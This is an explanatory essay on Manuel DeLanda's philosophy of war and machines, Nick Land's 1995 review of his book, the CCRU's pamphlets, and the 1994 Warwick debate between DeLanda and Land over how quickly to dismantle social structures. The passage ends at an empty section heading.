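# Manuel DeLanda's influence on Nick Land, the CCRU and accelerationism

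## The machinic phylum and the robot historian in DeLanda's 1991 book

Manuel DeLanda, born in Mexico City in 1952, is a philosopher who studies how order arises in matter, living things and societies without anyone planning it. His first book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), recounts the history of warfare as a history of machines, as a future robot would write it. Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, reviewed the book, and DeLanda spoke at Warwick conferences in 1994, 1995 and 1996. Land and the theorist Sadie Plant were the central figures of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a 1990s Warwick group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and computing. Much of accelerationism grew out of the group's writing. Accelerationists hold that people should intensify the disruptive processes of capitalism and technology instead of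 resisting them, or that those processes will intensify no matter what people do.

DeLanda came to philosophy from outside the universities. According to *De Landa Destratified* (1992), the critic Erik Davis's interview with him in Mondo 2000, he had moved to New York seventeen years earlier, studied art, made underground films and written 3D software, and still earned his living from computer graphics. Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography* lists only a few earlier papers, including a 1986 essay on codebreaking and surveillance. DeLanda's 1991 book on war ranges from Renaissance siege guns to satellite reconnaissance. The publisher's description, preserved on Monoskop's *Manuel DeLanda* page, presented smart weapons as one part of a larger "transfer of cognitive structures from humans to machines".

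### Strata, flows and thresholds

DeLanda took half of his vocabulary from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Their book *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) presents desire as a productive force in economies as well as minds, and capitalism as a system that keeps breaking up settled ways of life and binding the pieces into new ones. *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), which DeLanda relied on most, applies the same kind of analysis to rocks, animals, languages and armies. He told Mondo 2000 that Deleuze and Guattari were really "engineers of the year 2035".

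Deterritorialization, in their usage, is the uprooting of people, things or practices from the settings that fixed their role. A peasant who loses the land is deterritorialized, then reterritorialized on taking a factory job. Strata are hardened structures such as organisms, institutions and habits, and destratification is their loosening into freer flows. DeLanda illustrated this in 1992 with the mouth. As an organ for eating, it belongs to the food chain, which he considered the most stratified form of life. In birds the mouth also became capable of song, which freed it from its single job, but song then hardened into a way of marking territory. Some birds, he added, pick up notes from other species and sing far more elaborately than marking a territory requires.

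DeLanda saw rocks, organisms and languages as deposits left by flows of matter and energy. In his account, societies moved from hunting and gathering to cities much as a gas condenses and then crystallizes. He did not regard these changes as progress.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from nonlinear science, the study of systems whose response is out of proportion to the push they receive. When liquid moves slowly through a pipe, it flows smoothly, and a slightly harder push makes it flow only slightly faster. At a critical speed, the smooth flow breaks into eddies with smaller eddies inside them. DeLanda regards this apparent disorder as a complex sort of order, as John Protevi notes in the study outline *Manuel DeLanda*, because huge numbers of molecules have begun to move in a coordinated pattern. This is an example of self-organization, in which order appears from interactions among parts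 without outside direction or a central plan.

The critical speed is a singularity in the dynamical sense, a threshold at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. This differs from the "technological singularity", the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence escapes its makers' control. An attractor is a state or rhythm into which a system tends to settle, and a bifurcation is a change in the set of attractors.

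The book gives a military example of positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Gunpowder armies with mobile artillery were expensive. States that could afford them conquered territory, which brought in revenue to pay for more artillery. The loop favoured large states over independent cities and had no built-in stopping point.

DeLanda gave his clearest explanation of why ideas from the physics of liquids might apply to armies in *1000 Years of War*, a 2003 interview with the journal *CTheory*. He argued that attractors and bifurcations are properties of mathematical models and recur in models of quite different things. A soap bubble is round because its molecules minimize surface tension, and a salt crystal is a cube because its molecules minimize bonding energy. Both solve the problem of finding a minimum, but through different mechanisms. If a pattern can arise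 from such different mechanisms, it might also appear in societies, though DeLanda was careful to treat this only as a possibility.

### The machinic phylum

In biology, a phylum is one of the main branches of the tree of life. Deleuze and Guattari applied the word to technology in a discussion of metalworking in *A Thousand Plateaus*, and Christian Hubert's glossary entry *machinic phylum* collects the main passages. They say a machinic phylum, or technological lineage, exists wherever there is "a constellation of singularities" that certain operations can carry forward until they converge on definite traits. In swordmaking, the singularities are thresholds, such as the temperatures at which iron softens and melts and the rate of cooling needed to harden hot steel. The operations are heating, hammering and quenching, and the traits are the blade's hardness, edge and finish. Smiths who take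 metal through the same thresholds in the same way belong to one lineage, and a different set of thresholds and operations makes another.

A few pages later Deleuze and Guattari use the term much more broadly, for "matter in movement, in flux, in variation", natural or artificial. The artisan's role is to follow that movement. DeLanda (1997), in *The Machinic Phylum*, explains that they were arguing against the old philosophical view of matter as inert stuff that receives its form from outside. A blacksmith, for example, teases a form out of a material that already has tendencies of its own. DeLanda extends the idea to the time before life on Earth. Metals are powerful catalysts, substances that speed up or slow down a reaction without being used up, and metallic particles were already setting off reactions as they moved through the planet. He suggests that these reactions produced one chemical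 combination after another, without direction, until something like a metabolism appeared.

By 1991 DeLanda had made the broad sense the main one. Davis's review of the war book, which Burning Shore republished as *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2024), quotes DeLanda's definition of the machinic phylum as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe". These include molecules that suddenly synchronize and make a solution pulse regularly, and a bullet that becomes stable in flight once it spins fast enough. None of them needs a smith, and the line between living and non-living matter loses most of its importance.

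Deleuze and Guattari's narrow definition of the machinic phylum distinguishes one craft tradition from another. DeLanda's wider definition covers every self-organizing process in the universe, so it cannot explain why one army beat another. That explanation has to come from the particular thresholds involved. Protevi finds that DeLanda uses the term in two ways, for the onset of any self-organization and for the moment when a particular collection of men, animals and weapons starts to work as a system. DeLanda's military history depends mostly on the second.

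### Four levels, and one bullet

DeLanda sorts the components of a military machine into four levels. The first level is weapons and the defences against them. Tactics combines weapons and soldiers into formations that can fight a battle. Strategy links battles to one another and to politics, and logistics supplies the whole machine with food, fuel, money and manufactured goods. A good commander, like the smith, looks for the point at which all this material begins to act together.

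In DeLanda's account, armies went through three designs over three centuries. In the clockwork army of the eighteenth century, officers drilled beggars, convicts and displaced peasants into solid blocks. This army could carry out a plan but could hardly change it after the order to engage. Napoleon's army worked more like a motor. It drew on a reservoir of citizens' loyalty, and its soldiers could shift between formations. The German Blitzkrieg of the Second World War was a network in which radio linked tanks, aircraft and infantry, and junior officers made decisions that had once belonged to generals.

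The conoidal bullet, an elongated, pointed projectile that replaced the round musket ball, belongs to the period between Napoleon and the Blitzkrieg. Spiral grooves inside the rifle barrel spin the bullet so that it flies straight. Its most famous early version was the Minié bullet, and Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use*, dates a new era of gun violence from that design's arrival in the 1850s.

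The bullet's effects spread through the levels, starting with the foot soldier, who could now hit a target accurately from far away. DeLanda points out that infantry could defeat artillery, which had to take cover behind defensive positions, and that this upset the old ranking of the services. The tight formations of the clockwork army became a convenient target, so troops had to spread out. Officers could no longer direct their men by voice once they were scattered over a mile of broken ground, so decisions had to move down the ranks. Armies were slow to accept this change. Protevi's outline dates the intermediate stages from 1820 to 1940, and they include the storm trooper, a soldier who could fight in a team or alone as circumstances required.

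The example rests on a general argument about uncertainty. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything in war that spoils a plan, including weather, fear, bad luck and the enemy. A commander who tries to control every detail from the top needs an order for each detail and a report on each order, and the growing number of messages adds to the confusion they were meant to reduce. If he sets a goal and leaves the means to the people on the spot, each of them handles a small share of the uncertainty.

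The same bullet that dispersed authority on the battlefield helped to concentrate it in industry, and nobody could have predicted either effect from the bullet alone. Making rifles and ammunition in large numbers required engineered, mechanized production, and managers transferred craftsmen's skills to machines. Military orders were so big that they favoured firms with heavy capital, central command and close supervision of work. In *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (1998), DeLanda even says that armies have had their most important effects on civilian life during peacetime.

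In the book's introduction, DeLanda calls his use of self-organization "more analogical than mathematical". Asked about the phrase in 2003, he said that nobody has the right to claim an attractor without some mathematical evidence for one, and that he had not modelled warfare, either directly or through time series (runs of measurements such as prices or votes). Proper evidence would also include pushing the system, for instance by spending some money, and seeing whether it returned to its earlier state. The book contains no such evidence for any army. Its history of the bullet does not need it, since the effects of long-range fire on massed infantry do not depend on nonlinear mathematics. But the claim that a drilled regiment and a turbulent liquid pass through the same sort of threshold remains a suggestion.

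### The robot historian

DeLanda introduces the robot historian, his best-known figure, in the first few pages, before the military material. He supposes that the intelligent machines of the future include historians "committed to tracing the various technological lineages that gave rise to their species". *Prolegomena to a Future Robot History* (Vaccari and Barnet, 2009) quotes much of the passage. A human historian might want to know how people built clocks and motors, but the robot would care more about how these machines affected people. It would stress that when clockwork was the dominant technology, people imagined the world as a system of cogs and wheels. *Some Remarks on the Legacy of Madame Francine Descartes* (Pettman, 2017) quotes this line in the course of a satire. The robot would give humans a minor part, as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers",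 a species that happened to lack reproductive organs for one stretch of its evolution.

Using a robot narrator changes which events count, so DeLanda can follow a thing like the conoidal bullet across a century without discussing each inventor and general. It also draws attention to a process that DeLanda believes took place, in which logical structures "migrated" from the human body to circuits. People once solved problems by rules of thumb held in their heads and hands, and logicians turned some of those rules into notation. The nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole broke the syllogism down into operations such as AND and OR, and Claude Shannon later showed that electrical circuits could perform them. Readers can check DeLanda's claim against the history of computing, and it does not assume that any machine wanted anything.

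The independence of the machine species is a premise of DeLanda's story, which is set in the future. He words it conditionally, writing that the role of humans *would be seen as* that of insects by a fictional narrator. He did take the possibility seriously. According to Protevi's outline, *Manuel DeLanda*, the second chapter discusses John von Neumann's theoretical design for a machine that can build copies of itself, and the prospect that weapons beyond a certain level of complexity might reproduce without people. But in the historical chapters, human institutions, especially the army's purchasing office, select among machines. The US Army Signal Corps, for example, paid for half of transistor development in 1953.

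Vaccari and Barnet like the robot historian and want to extend its work, but they also give the best reasons to be cautious about the evolutionary language. They cite the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who ran his collection of cornets through the computer program he used to draw family trees of trilobites. The tree came out tangled because instrument makers, unlike trilobites, could copy good ideas from other branches and bring back old designs. Vaccari and Barnet also cite the economist Richard Nelson's objection that evolutionary analogies leave out human purpose, which shapes both the variations people invent and the ones they choose. Arms designers usually know what their weapons are for, unlike an insect that pollinates a flower without knowing it is helping.

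A year after the book appeared, DeLanda used the image again, this time in his own voice. He told Mondo 2000 that perhaps consciousness could skip organic life and pass into silicon by way of human beings, and that we "might just be insects pollinating machines" that have no reproductive organs at present. He was speculating, in a conversation that also covered psychedelic mushrooms and the Himalayas. But the remark shows that the idea attracted him, and readers in the 1990s had some excuse for taking the robot's view as DeLanda's. Pettman compares the image to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's earlier remark that humans are the sex organs of the machine world, so a later writer's use of it is weak evidence that the writer got it from DeLanda.

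### Humans out of the loop

Although its narrator is detached, the book warns about what DeLanda calls predatory machines, weapons that select and attack their targets without a human decision. DeLanda argues that military discipline has always tried to remove individual judgement from the control loop, the cycle of gathering information, deciding, acting and looking at the result. At first this meant drilling soldiers until they moved like parts of a clock. Computers offered a way to remove the soldier as well, and predatory machines would be the end point of this process.

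He describes a fairly undramatic route to it. Small, cheap electronics flood headquarters with data, and commanders become managers of information. Expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, help them cope. The programs only advise at first, but the data arrive faster than anyone can read them, so commanders are tempted to let the programs decide. DeLanda places the threshold at this change from an advisory to an executive role. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding work on both battle management and autonomous weapons under its Strategic Computing programme.

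DeLanda thought this was a military mistake as well as a danger. Automation does not eliminate friction, and a commander who removes the people on the spot loses those best able to absorb it. With nuclear weapons in the system, a breakdown could be fatal to everyone. He thought designers of the interface between people and computers could use the machine either to replace human judgement or to extend it. Davis's review lists the measures DeLanda favoured for keeping people involved, including better interfaces and networks without a central controller, and remarks that on this argument people win freedom from the machines by following the machines' lead. In a 1993 review archived by Elon University, *Wired*'s reviewer took the book as a statement of hope for anyone working towards decentralized and humane relations with machines, though DeLanda himself expected the military to ignore his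 advice.

In the 2003 interview, DeLanda said that he had "very strongly criticized" the drive to get humans out of the loop, both throughout the book and in his only live lecture to the military, and that he wanted soldiers in the field to have more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. The book's chapters support this retrospective account. Asked about an American drone strike that had killed six suspected al-Qaida members in Yemen, he replied that the threshold he had warned against had not yet been crossed, because a person had been guiding the aircraft remotely. When Davis republished his review on Burning Shore in April 2024, he wrote that outsiders could not know how far armies were using AI and autonomous weapons in Gaza and Ukraine, but that defence organizations around the world were embracing the kind of war DeLanda had described.

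## What Nick Land and the CCRU took from DeLanda

Nick Land taught philosophy at Warwick from 1987 to 1998. *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy* (Overy, 2015) describes his aim in those years as a philosophy free of every notion that comes from the experience of being a human subject. DeLanda's history of warfare, which has a machine as its narrator, was likely to interest him. Land published one book at Warwick, a 1992 study of Georges Bataille, the French writer on excess, sacrifice and death. The rest of his work was essays and talks, which began as close readings of Kant and moved steadily towards science fiction.

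The CCRU changed character after its founder, Sadie Plant, left Warwick. Peter Heft edited *Abstract Culture* (2024), a reissue of the group's pamphlets from 1997 to 1999. He agrees with a Warwick contemporary that the early group was more feminist and queer than its later reputation suggests. Overy counts Plant, Mark Fisher, Steve Goodman and Robin Mackay among the core members, and Kodwo Eshun, who wrote about music and science fiction, among the associates.

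### DeLanda at Warwick

DeLanda spoke at Virtual Futures, a series of conferences on technology and culture at Warwick. Tyler gives the dates and titles of his talks. On 8 May 1994 DeLanda discussed computer simulation as a research tool. He contrasted early artificial intelligence, in which programmers wrote the rules from the top down, with artificial life, in which simple parts interact and researchers watch what emerges. He returned on 26 May 1995 with "The Geology of Morals", named after a chapter of *A Thousand Plateaus*. On 3 May 1996 he gave two talks, one about markets and one attacking social constructivism, the view that social convention shapes what counts as scientific knowledge.

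Land presented "Meltdown", one of his best-known texts, at the 1994 conference. In 1998 the Warwick philosophy journal *Pli* ran DeLanda's essay "Homes: Meshwork or Hierarchy?" in the same issue as Land's "Mechanomics", and a Routledge volume named after the conferences placed DeLanda's 1994 talk just before Land's "Cybergothic". Land therefore had the opportunity to take ideas from DeLanda for at least four years. The source for what he made of them is a ten-page review in the journal *Theory, Culture and Society*.

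### The 1995 review

In *Machines and Technocultural Complexity*, Land discusses DeLanda's war book alongside a guide to Deleuze and Guattari by Brian Massumi, who translated *A Thousand Plateaus* into English. He admires both authors but prefers DeLanda, whose book he considers quite possibly "the most theoretically sophisticated concrete history of information technology" in any language. He complains that Massumi still puts his hopes in politics and in small groups of heroic rebels, whereas DeLanda finds structures loosening without any rebellion, inside the army's own command centres.

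This is why Land calls the book "a study in the limits of power". He follows DeLanda's case against central command closely, with page references, and stresses that institutions that insist on central command suffer under competition. Land quotes DeLanda on Vietnam, where pursuing total certainty increased the flow of information and so made the outcome less certain. He also quotes DeLanda's comparison between computer networks and the conoidal bullet, both of which forced the military to disperse control. Land adds that when competition slackens, institutions go back to sacrificing efficiency for uniformity.

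Land also restates the argument in terms of heat, saying that weapons, tactics, strategy and logistics all work by exporting disorder. A good army passes its confusion down to many small units, much as an engine must shed heat to keep running. This fairly summarizes what DeLanda says about friction and highlights the link with thermodynamics.

Land accurately quotes DeLanda's sentence about the robot historian, insects and machine-flowers, with one cut after the words "robot historian". He includes the opening, in which the robot "would hardly be bothered" that a human put the first motor together, and continues to the end of the sentence. The second half of the quotation matches the wording in Davis's review of the book. Land keeps DeLanda's conditional "would be seen as" and introduces the robot as an image that DeLanda "floats".

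Land uses the sentence for a different purpose. In the book, it is part of a comparison between two historians, one human and one robot, who would ask different questions about the same past. Land leaves out the human historian and puts the quotation directly after his own claim that the flattening of institutions "is not the result of intentional human action". He thus uses the robot's lack of interest in human inventors to support a claim about causes. It does not support that claim, because a historian may ignore people's intentions without showing that those intentions had no effect. DeLanda's military cases support Land's claim better, because in them commanders gave up control because they were losing battles, not because they wanted to.

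Land also reads the passage's insects and flowers as a play on the wasp and the orchid, Deleuze and Guattari's favourite example of two species that evolve together and change each other. In DeLanda's version, the insects serve the flowers only until the flowers no longer need them. Land's own essays are closer to this one-sided relationship than to the mutual one.

Land's most philosophical complaint is that DeLanda's account keeps "transcendent features", by which Land means things that stand outside the process they are supposed to explain. DeLanda includes mathematics and physics in human history but still treats science as separate from the economy. Land thinks the history of thermodynamics is the history of engines and commerce, and that anyone who separates them will end up moralizing about social change. He points out that Benoit Mandelbrot first applied the rescaling techniques of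 chaos research to market prices.

Land also finds the book repetitive and, for 1991, oddly full of "Cold War obsessions" with nuclear confrontation. He is surprised that DeLanda, such an effective critic of central command, believes in the strength of Japan's state-led industry. DeLanda takes seriously the "fifth generation" project, a government programme to build computers for artificial intelligence. Land expects the project to waste a great deal of money, and thinks Japan's real advantages are a fairly disciplined government budget and a high rate of household saving.

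Land says little about DeLanda's main warning. He mentions the military drive to take humans out of the loop, as a symptom of the wish for predictable behaviour, but not the predatory machine to which DeLanda thought that drive would lead. He also passes over the book's "occasional rallying cries" in half a sentence. A reader who knew the book only from Land would learn that central control fails, but not that DeLanda wanted people to keep a share of control.

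### From a threshold to the end of history

A singularity in DeLanda's sense is a fairly ordinary threshold, and crossing it can be reversed. There are many such thresholds, with no final one. For example, turbulent water in a pipe flows smoothly again if someone turns the tap down far enough.

Land knew this sense of the word, since he copies DeLanda's explanation of it into the review. But his own paraphrase, which follows almost immediately, already changes the meaning. He writes that small differences grow through positive feedback until, at a singular point, the process "locks in" to an "artificial destiny". The physics of turbulence does not require the process to lock in permanently.

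In "Meltdown", Land imagines a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth around 1500, when long-distance navigation and rational bookkeeping set off a self-reinforcing expansion of trade. He dates the later thresholds to 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the halving continued forever, the gaps would total 512 years, so the infinite series of thresholds would converge on 2012. In their introduction to Land's collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Mackay and his co-editor Ray Brassier also give 2012 as the year in which Land's circuit reaches infinite density. Land calls the pattern a logistic curve, although an ordinary logistic curve levels off.

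This singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and it is much closer to the "technological singularity" of runaway machine intelligence than to eddies in a pipe. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," Land writes. The year 2012 passed without such an event, though it is hard to hold a text that mixes theory with fiction to its dates. Elsewhere in "Meltdown", Land uses the plural "singularities" in a sense close to DeLanda's, for points at which separate parts begin to work as one machine. He does not keep the two meanings apart, which gives the newer one some of the scientific authority of the older.

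Land also changes DeLanda's treatment of time. DeLanda's robot lives in the future and studies the past without affecting it. Land's "Machinic Desire" (1993), collected in *Fanged Noumena*, opens by describing the androids of the film *Blade Runner*, who pass as human, as infiltrators from a future machine order. Land goes on to say that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself entirely out of its enemy's resources. On this account, artificial intelligence already exists in the future and is drawing people towards it, rather than arriving one day in a laboratory.

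Land's argument for this rests on feedback. Freud had described a drive as tending towards quiet, as when hunger leads to eating and then stops. Land replaces this with positive feedback, in which stimulation leads to more stimulation, and he says that such systems steer by "outcomes yet to come". In a modest sense, any controlled system does this. A thermostat steers a room towards a temperature the room has not yet reached, but the setting already exists in the thermostat, and nothing travels backwards in time. Land rejects both the mechanical explanation and the explanation by purpose, and it is hard to see what observation could distinguish the invasion he describes from an ordinary runaway process moving forwards.

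The third change is in what drives history. DeLanda follows armies, whereas Land is interested in commerce throughout the review, most clearly in the pages on Massumi. There he objects to the figure of the greedy capitalist and suggests that automatically run pension funds better represent what capital has become. He also lists the forces he thinks are really loosening society, including China's economic growth and the spread of distributed computing.

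"Meltdown" centres on these forces rather than on DeLanda's armies. In it, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and governments try to catch up. There are still wars, but world trade comes out of each one stronger, having destroyed a series of obstacles from the Holy Roman Empire to the Soviet bloc. DeLanda analyses Napoleon's army as a motor, whereas "Meltdown" mentions only Napoleon's Continental System, his blockade of British trade, as another barrier that commerce overcame.

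### DeLanda in the CCRU's pamphlets

Eshun names DeLanda in "Motion Capture", a spoken piece about black electronic music in the first issue of *Abstract Culture* (1997). While discussing John Coltrane, who took a psychedelic drug in 1965 and then recorded *Om*, Eshun recalls DeLanda's idea that a person who is tripping becomes a "liquid computer", and thinks this is more or less what happened to Coltrane. The remark fits DeLanda's 1992 interview with Mondo 2000 and owes nothing obvious to the war book. The interview's introduction lists psychedelic experience as one of his three main influences, and according to Tyler, DeLanda talked in the interview about liquids as natural computers. Eshun reprinted the piece in his 1998 book *More Brilliant than the Sun*, so the reference reached readers well beyond Warwick.

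Steve Metcalf's essay on guerrilla war in the second issue resembles DeLanda's work but may not draw on it. Metcalf describes small bands that scatter while a centralized army overextends itself looking for them, and he uses the phrase "machinic phylum" in a passage made up largely of graffiti tags. For his account of guerrilla fighting, however, he cites Robert Taber's *The War of the Flea* and Mao's handbook on guerrilla warfare. He also writes of "stratometers" and "deleometers", imaginary instruments for measuring how rigid or fluid something is. DeLanda discussed stratometers with Mondo 2000, but both words come from the opening chapter of *A Thousand Plateaus*, and Metcalf could have taken them directly from there.

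"Swarmachines", which the group signed collectively, draws most visibly on Land. It repeats the first six dates of "Meltdown" and gives each a name, a ruling centre and a method of control, from "Leviathan" in 1500 to "Babylon" in 1996. The theory it quotes by page number comes from *Anti-Oedipus*. Fisher and Mackay's "PoMophobia", an attack on postmodern irony, takes its account of capitalism from the same book and otherwise draws on Baudrillard, Nietzsche and the critic Fredric Jameson.

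### Citation, common source or resemblance

The review shows that Land read DeLanda carefully and approved of much of what he found. It is weaker evidence that DeLanda influenced Land's other work, because Land may already have held the views he admired in the book. "Circuitries" (1992) and "Machinic Desire" (1993) came out before the review, but Land may have read the war book before writing them, since it was published in 1991 and he does not say when he first read it.

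Land certainly had some of his ideas before DeLanda's book appeared. His essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" was published in the winter of 1988–89, more than a year earlier. As Mackay and Brassier explain, the essay already presents capitalism as a force that dissolves families and nations through trade and then props them up again. Land took this idea from Deleuze and Guattari, who call the two processes deterritorialization and reterritorialization.

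Most of the vocabulary that Land and DeLanda share also comes from a common source. The machinic phylum, strata, and the wasp and the orchid are all in *A Thousand Plateaus*. Its chapter on the geology of morals gave DeLanda the title of his 1995 talk, and the chapter's name appears on a page of diagrams in *Fanged Noumena*. DeLanda relied mainly on *A Thousand Plateaus*, while Overy finds that Land preferred *Anti-Oedipus* and traces Land's idea of machinic desire through Freud and the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. DeLanda's self-organizing matter has no pull towards death, whereas Land, according to Mackay and Brassier, gave Deleuze and Guattari's machines such a pull and removed whatever in their work celebrated life.

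Land drew on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, for the concept of feedback. In "Circuitries" he accuses Wiener's school of treating positive feedback as a fault that ends in breakdown. He distinguishes circuits that keep a system stable, circuits that run away briefly and burn out, and circuits that run away over the long term by redesigning themselves. Land is interested in the third kind. DeLanda's loop between artillery, conquest and revenue could be an example of it, but Land does not mention DeLanda when he draws this distinction.

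"Machinic Desire" draws on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith and the roboticist Hans Moravec to argue that machines use humans as a temporary means of reproduction, although this seems the idea Land was most likely to have borrowed from DeLanda. In Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life, clay crystals were the first things to copy themselves, and carbon molecules used them as scaffolding until the molecules could do without it. Land then quotes Moravec, who thought that a similar handover was under way from biology to machines. The logic is the same as that of DeLanda's insects and machine-flowers, but Land's footnote is to Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), published three years before DeLanda's book.

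The indexes of *Fanged Noumena* also suggest that DeLanda was not a major influence on Land. Wiener, Moravec, Bataille, William Gibson, Clausewitz, and Deleuze and Guattari all have entries in the index of names, but DeLanda has none. The index of subjects has no entry for the machinic phylum. This evidence is limited, because an index lists names and topics rather than influences, and because the editors left out the 1995 review, in which Land quotes DeLanda on page after page. Still, the volume covers twenty years of Land's writing, and a thinker he relied on heavily ought to appear somewhere in it.

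The strongest case that Land drew on DeLanda concerns the failure of central control. In "Circuitries", Land writes that planning is a symptom of badly designed systems and that domination is a kind of stupidity, which closely resembles DeLanda's account of generals who try to direct every detail. But Land cites Nietzsche there, who held that masters do not need intelligence and so do not have it. Unlike Nietzsche, DeLanda could offer a detailed record of armies that had learned from defeat that central control fails, and Land quoted this record more than any other part of the book when he reviewed it.

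## DeLanda and Land on how fast to break structures down

DeLanda and Land agreed that central control fails, but disagreed about what people should do as the structures around them loosen. They argued about this before an audience on 8 May 1994, at the Virtual Futures conference at Warwick. DeLanda had spoken that morning. Land gave the last talk of the three-day conference, "Meltdown", in which runaway technology sweeps human society away, and a discussion followed.

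The account of that discussion comes from *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* (1994). Stivale, who taught French at Wayne State University and had also given a talk, emailed it to a discussion list on 28 May. He called it a reconstruction, so the phrasing of the replies is mostly his, and he warned that it left out the context of Land's talk and of the days before it. He also disagreed with part of the Warwick group, which he thought treated destratification as a way of talking that gave nobody any practical means of changing anything. He complained that even his not smoking could count as a failure to deterritorialize.

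### The discussion after "Meltdown"

David Porush, from the Technion in Israel, asked where the pleasure in Land's vision came from, and whether it was pleasure in horror. The performance artist Stelarc asked whether Land was presenting a kind of technophobia. Land answered that the fear belonged to top-down hierarchies, not to him. Stelarc objected that Land attributed a lot of intention to the hierarchy while having his own intention to disable it, and that Land talked as if an intelligent, self-regulating network without a centre already existed. Stelarc agreed that digital systems were invading the body, but thought that in some ways they enhanced what it means to be human.

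DeLanda then argued that Deleuze and Guattari had preached destratifying "like crazy" in *Anti-Oedipus*, but had aged and become more careful by *A Thousand Plateaus*, eight years later. He concluded that anyone who wants a less homogeneous world should resist pragmatically and avoid breaking down strata too fast, because strata that people destroy carelessly fall back on them harder than ever. DeLanda shared Land's wish to loosen structures but objected to how fast Land wanted to do it.

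Land contested this "vociferously", according to Stivale. He refused to treat the two books as the opinions of two men who could grow older and wiser, and read them instead as texts whose meaning did not depend on anyone's intentions. He also attacked DeLanda's use of the word "we", which he called a very stratified "readout". This objection is serious because DeLanda's argument needs somebody to be careful, and if that somebody is one of the hardened structures, the advice to go slowly may only serve to preserve it.

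Stivale records someone replying that people act on strata through their subjectivity and never destratify entirely without it. He attributes the reply to "Landa", a slip that could mean either man, but the point fits DeLanda's views and contradicts what Land had just argued.

Stephen Pfohl, a sociologist, joined in. He objected to Land's term "post-human" and thought it irresponsible to discuss these matters only as flows. Ivan Benjamin said that people deal with the future through the present, and that Land risked having nothing to say about the present. Land found this bizarrely over-defensive and replied that there were already strategies for using the tools at hand. When Benjamin asked for an example that the rest of them could use, Land fell "(dramatically) silent". Stelarc offered one instead, suggesting that artists could subvert fixed habits of perception.

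Porush went back to pleasure. He thought "Meltdown" both warned of an apocalypse and embraced it, and that it was irresponsible to offer this as enjoyment. Land said he had little sympathy with the concept of responsibility. He called it a crushing form of stratification and asked whether being responsible really puts anyone on the side of the angels. He thought people cling to responsibility because it gives them a sense of control, which he saw as part of the problem. DeLanda's account of over-controlling generals lends this some support. Diane Beddoes, a philosopher at Warwick, told Land he needed a better story than an instruction to deterritorialize.

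### DeLanda's case for caution

DeLanda had worked out his position before he came to Warwick. In 1992 he told Mondo 2000 that people have "absolutely no control" at a bifurcation, where the smallest fluctuation can make things go wrong and no one can predict what will happen. He gave the example of Nazism, saying that its battle tactics worked because they were very destratified, but that the movement "bounced off the wall" and hardened into something more evil and resentful. He thought the Weathermen, American militants from the 1960s student movement, had failed through impatience, since they wanted everything within the decade, and had ended up blowing themselves up. He compared them to the singer Jim Morrison, who he said thought that more and more acid would get him through to the other side.

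He also based an argument on Chris Langton's computer science research. Langton studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that complex patterns appeared only when the rules were neither too rigid nor too loose. Researchers compared the rigid, intermediate and loose conditions to solids, liquids and gases, and DeLanda applied the comparison to his own experience with drugs. A moderate dose made his thinking liquid. Once, in Central Park, he smoked one joint too many during a very good trip and went "gaseous", which terrified him. If this comparison holds for societies, total destratification would also destroy the self-organization that Land admired.

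DeLanda recommended learning to live near a bifurcation without crossing it. He also advised people to always keep a small piece of territory where they could go back and sleep after a day of destratification.

Much of this comes almost word for word from the sixth chapter of *A Thousand Plateaus*. Deleuze and Guattari write "Not wisdom, caution" and recommend a very fine file over a sledgehammer. They say that staying stratified is less bad than throwing the strata into a suicidal collapse, "which brings them back down on us heavier than ever". DeLanda's summary at Warwick was therefore accurate, although the chapter also encourages readers to go further in dismantling the self.

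DeLanda's piece of territory follows the original more loosely. Deleuze and Guattari's "small plot of new land" appears in a list of ways to experiment from inside a stratum, and it sounds more like newly gained ground than a place to sleep. DeLanda's resting place is closer to another sentence in the chapter, where Deleuze and Guattari advise keeping enough of the organism for it to re-form each dawn.

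The Nazi example fits the book less well. Deleuze and Guattari call a movement out of a fixed structure a line of flight. In their ninth chapter they warn that such a movement can turn into pure destruction as well as be recaptured. They distinguish totalitarian states, which try to block every way out, from fascism, which begins as an escape and ends in the suicide of the state. In 1992 DeLanda mentioned the "smell of death" around Nazism, but at Warwick, in Stivale's account, he warned only that strata return. The danger of pure destruction was more relevant to "Meltdown", in which no human order comes back. In both chapters Deleuze and Guattari also deny that they are talking about a death drive, which separates them from the version of their theory that Land had developed.

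Deleuze and Guattari anticipate Land's objection to "we" in the same sixth chapter. "But who is this we that is not me," they ask, since the subject belongs to a stratum just as the organism does. Unlike Land, they conclude that readers should keep "small rations of subjectivity" in order to respond to the reality around them.

### Was *Anti-Oedipus* reckless?

Stivale thought the quarrel arose because some people at Warwick preferred *Anti-Oedipus* for its unrelenting politics. He rejected the idea that it was a dispute between Americans and Warwick, since people at Warwick disagreed among themselves.

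However, DeLanda draws too sharp a contrast between the two books. In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari describe how money, goods and labour escaped the rules that had governed them, and how the state kept imposing new ones. Ancient Rome had private land, great fortunes, production for the market and dispossessed producers, yet it developed a slave regime rather than capitalism. In feudal Europe, the growth of towns and markets often strengthened feudal relations. The earlier book therefore already contains the idea that old structures grow back, though more as a description of history than as advice.

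The Roman and medieval changes took generations, yet the old structures still came back, so excessive speed cannot be the only cause of their return. DeLanda also offered no measure of "too fast" apart from a bad outcome, and he chose his examples from movements he already knew had failed, so they illustrate his claim without testing it.

### What each of them said later

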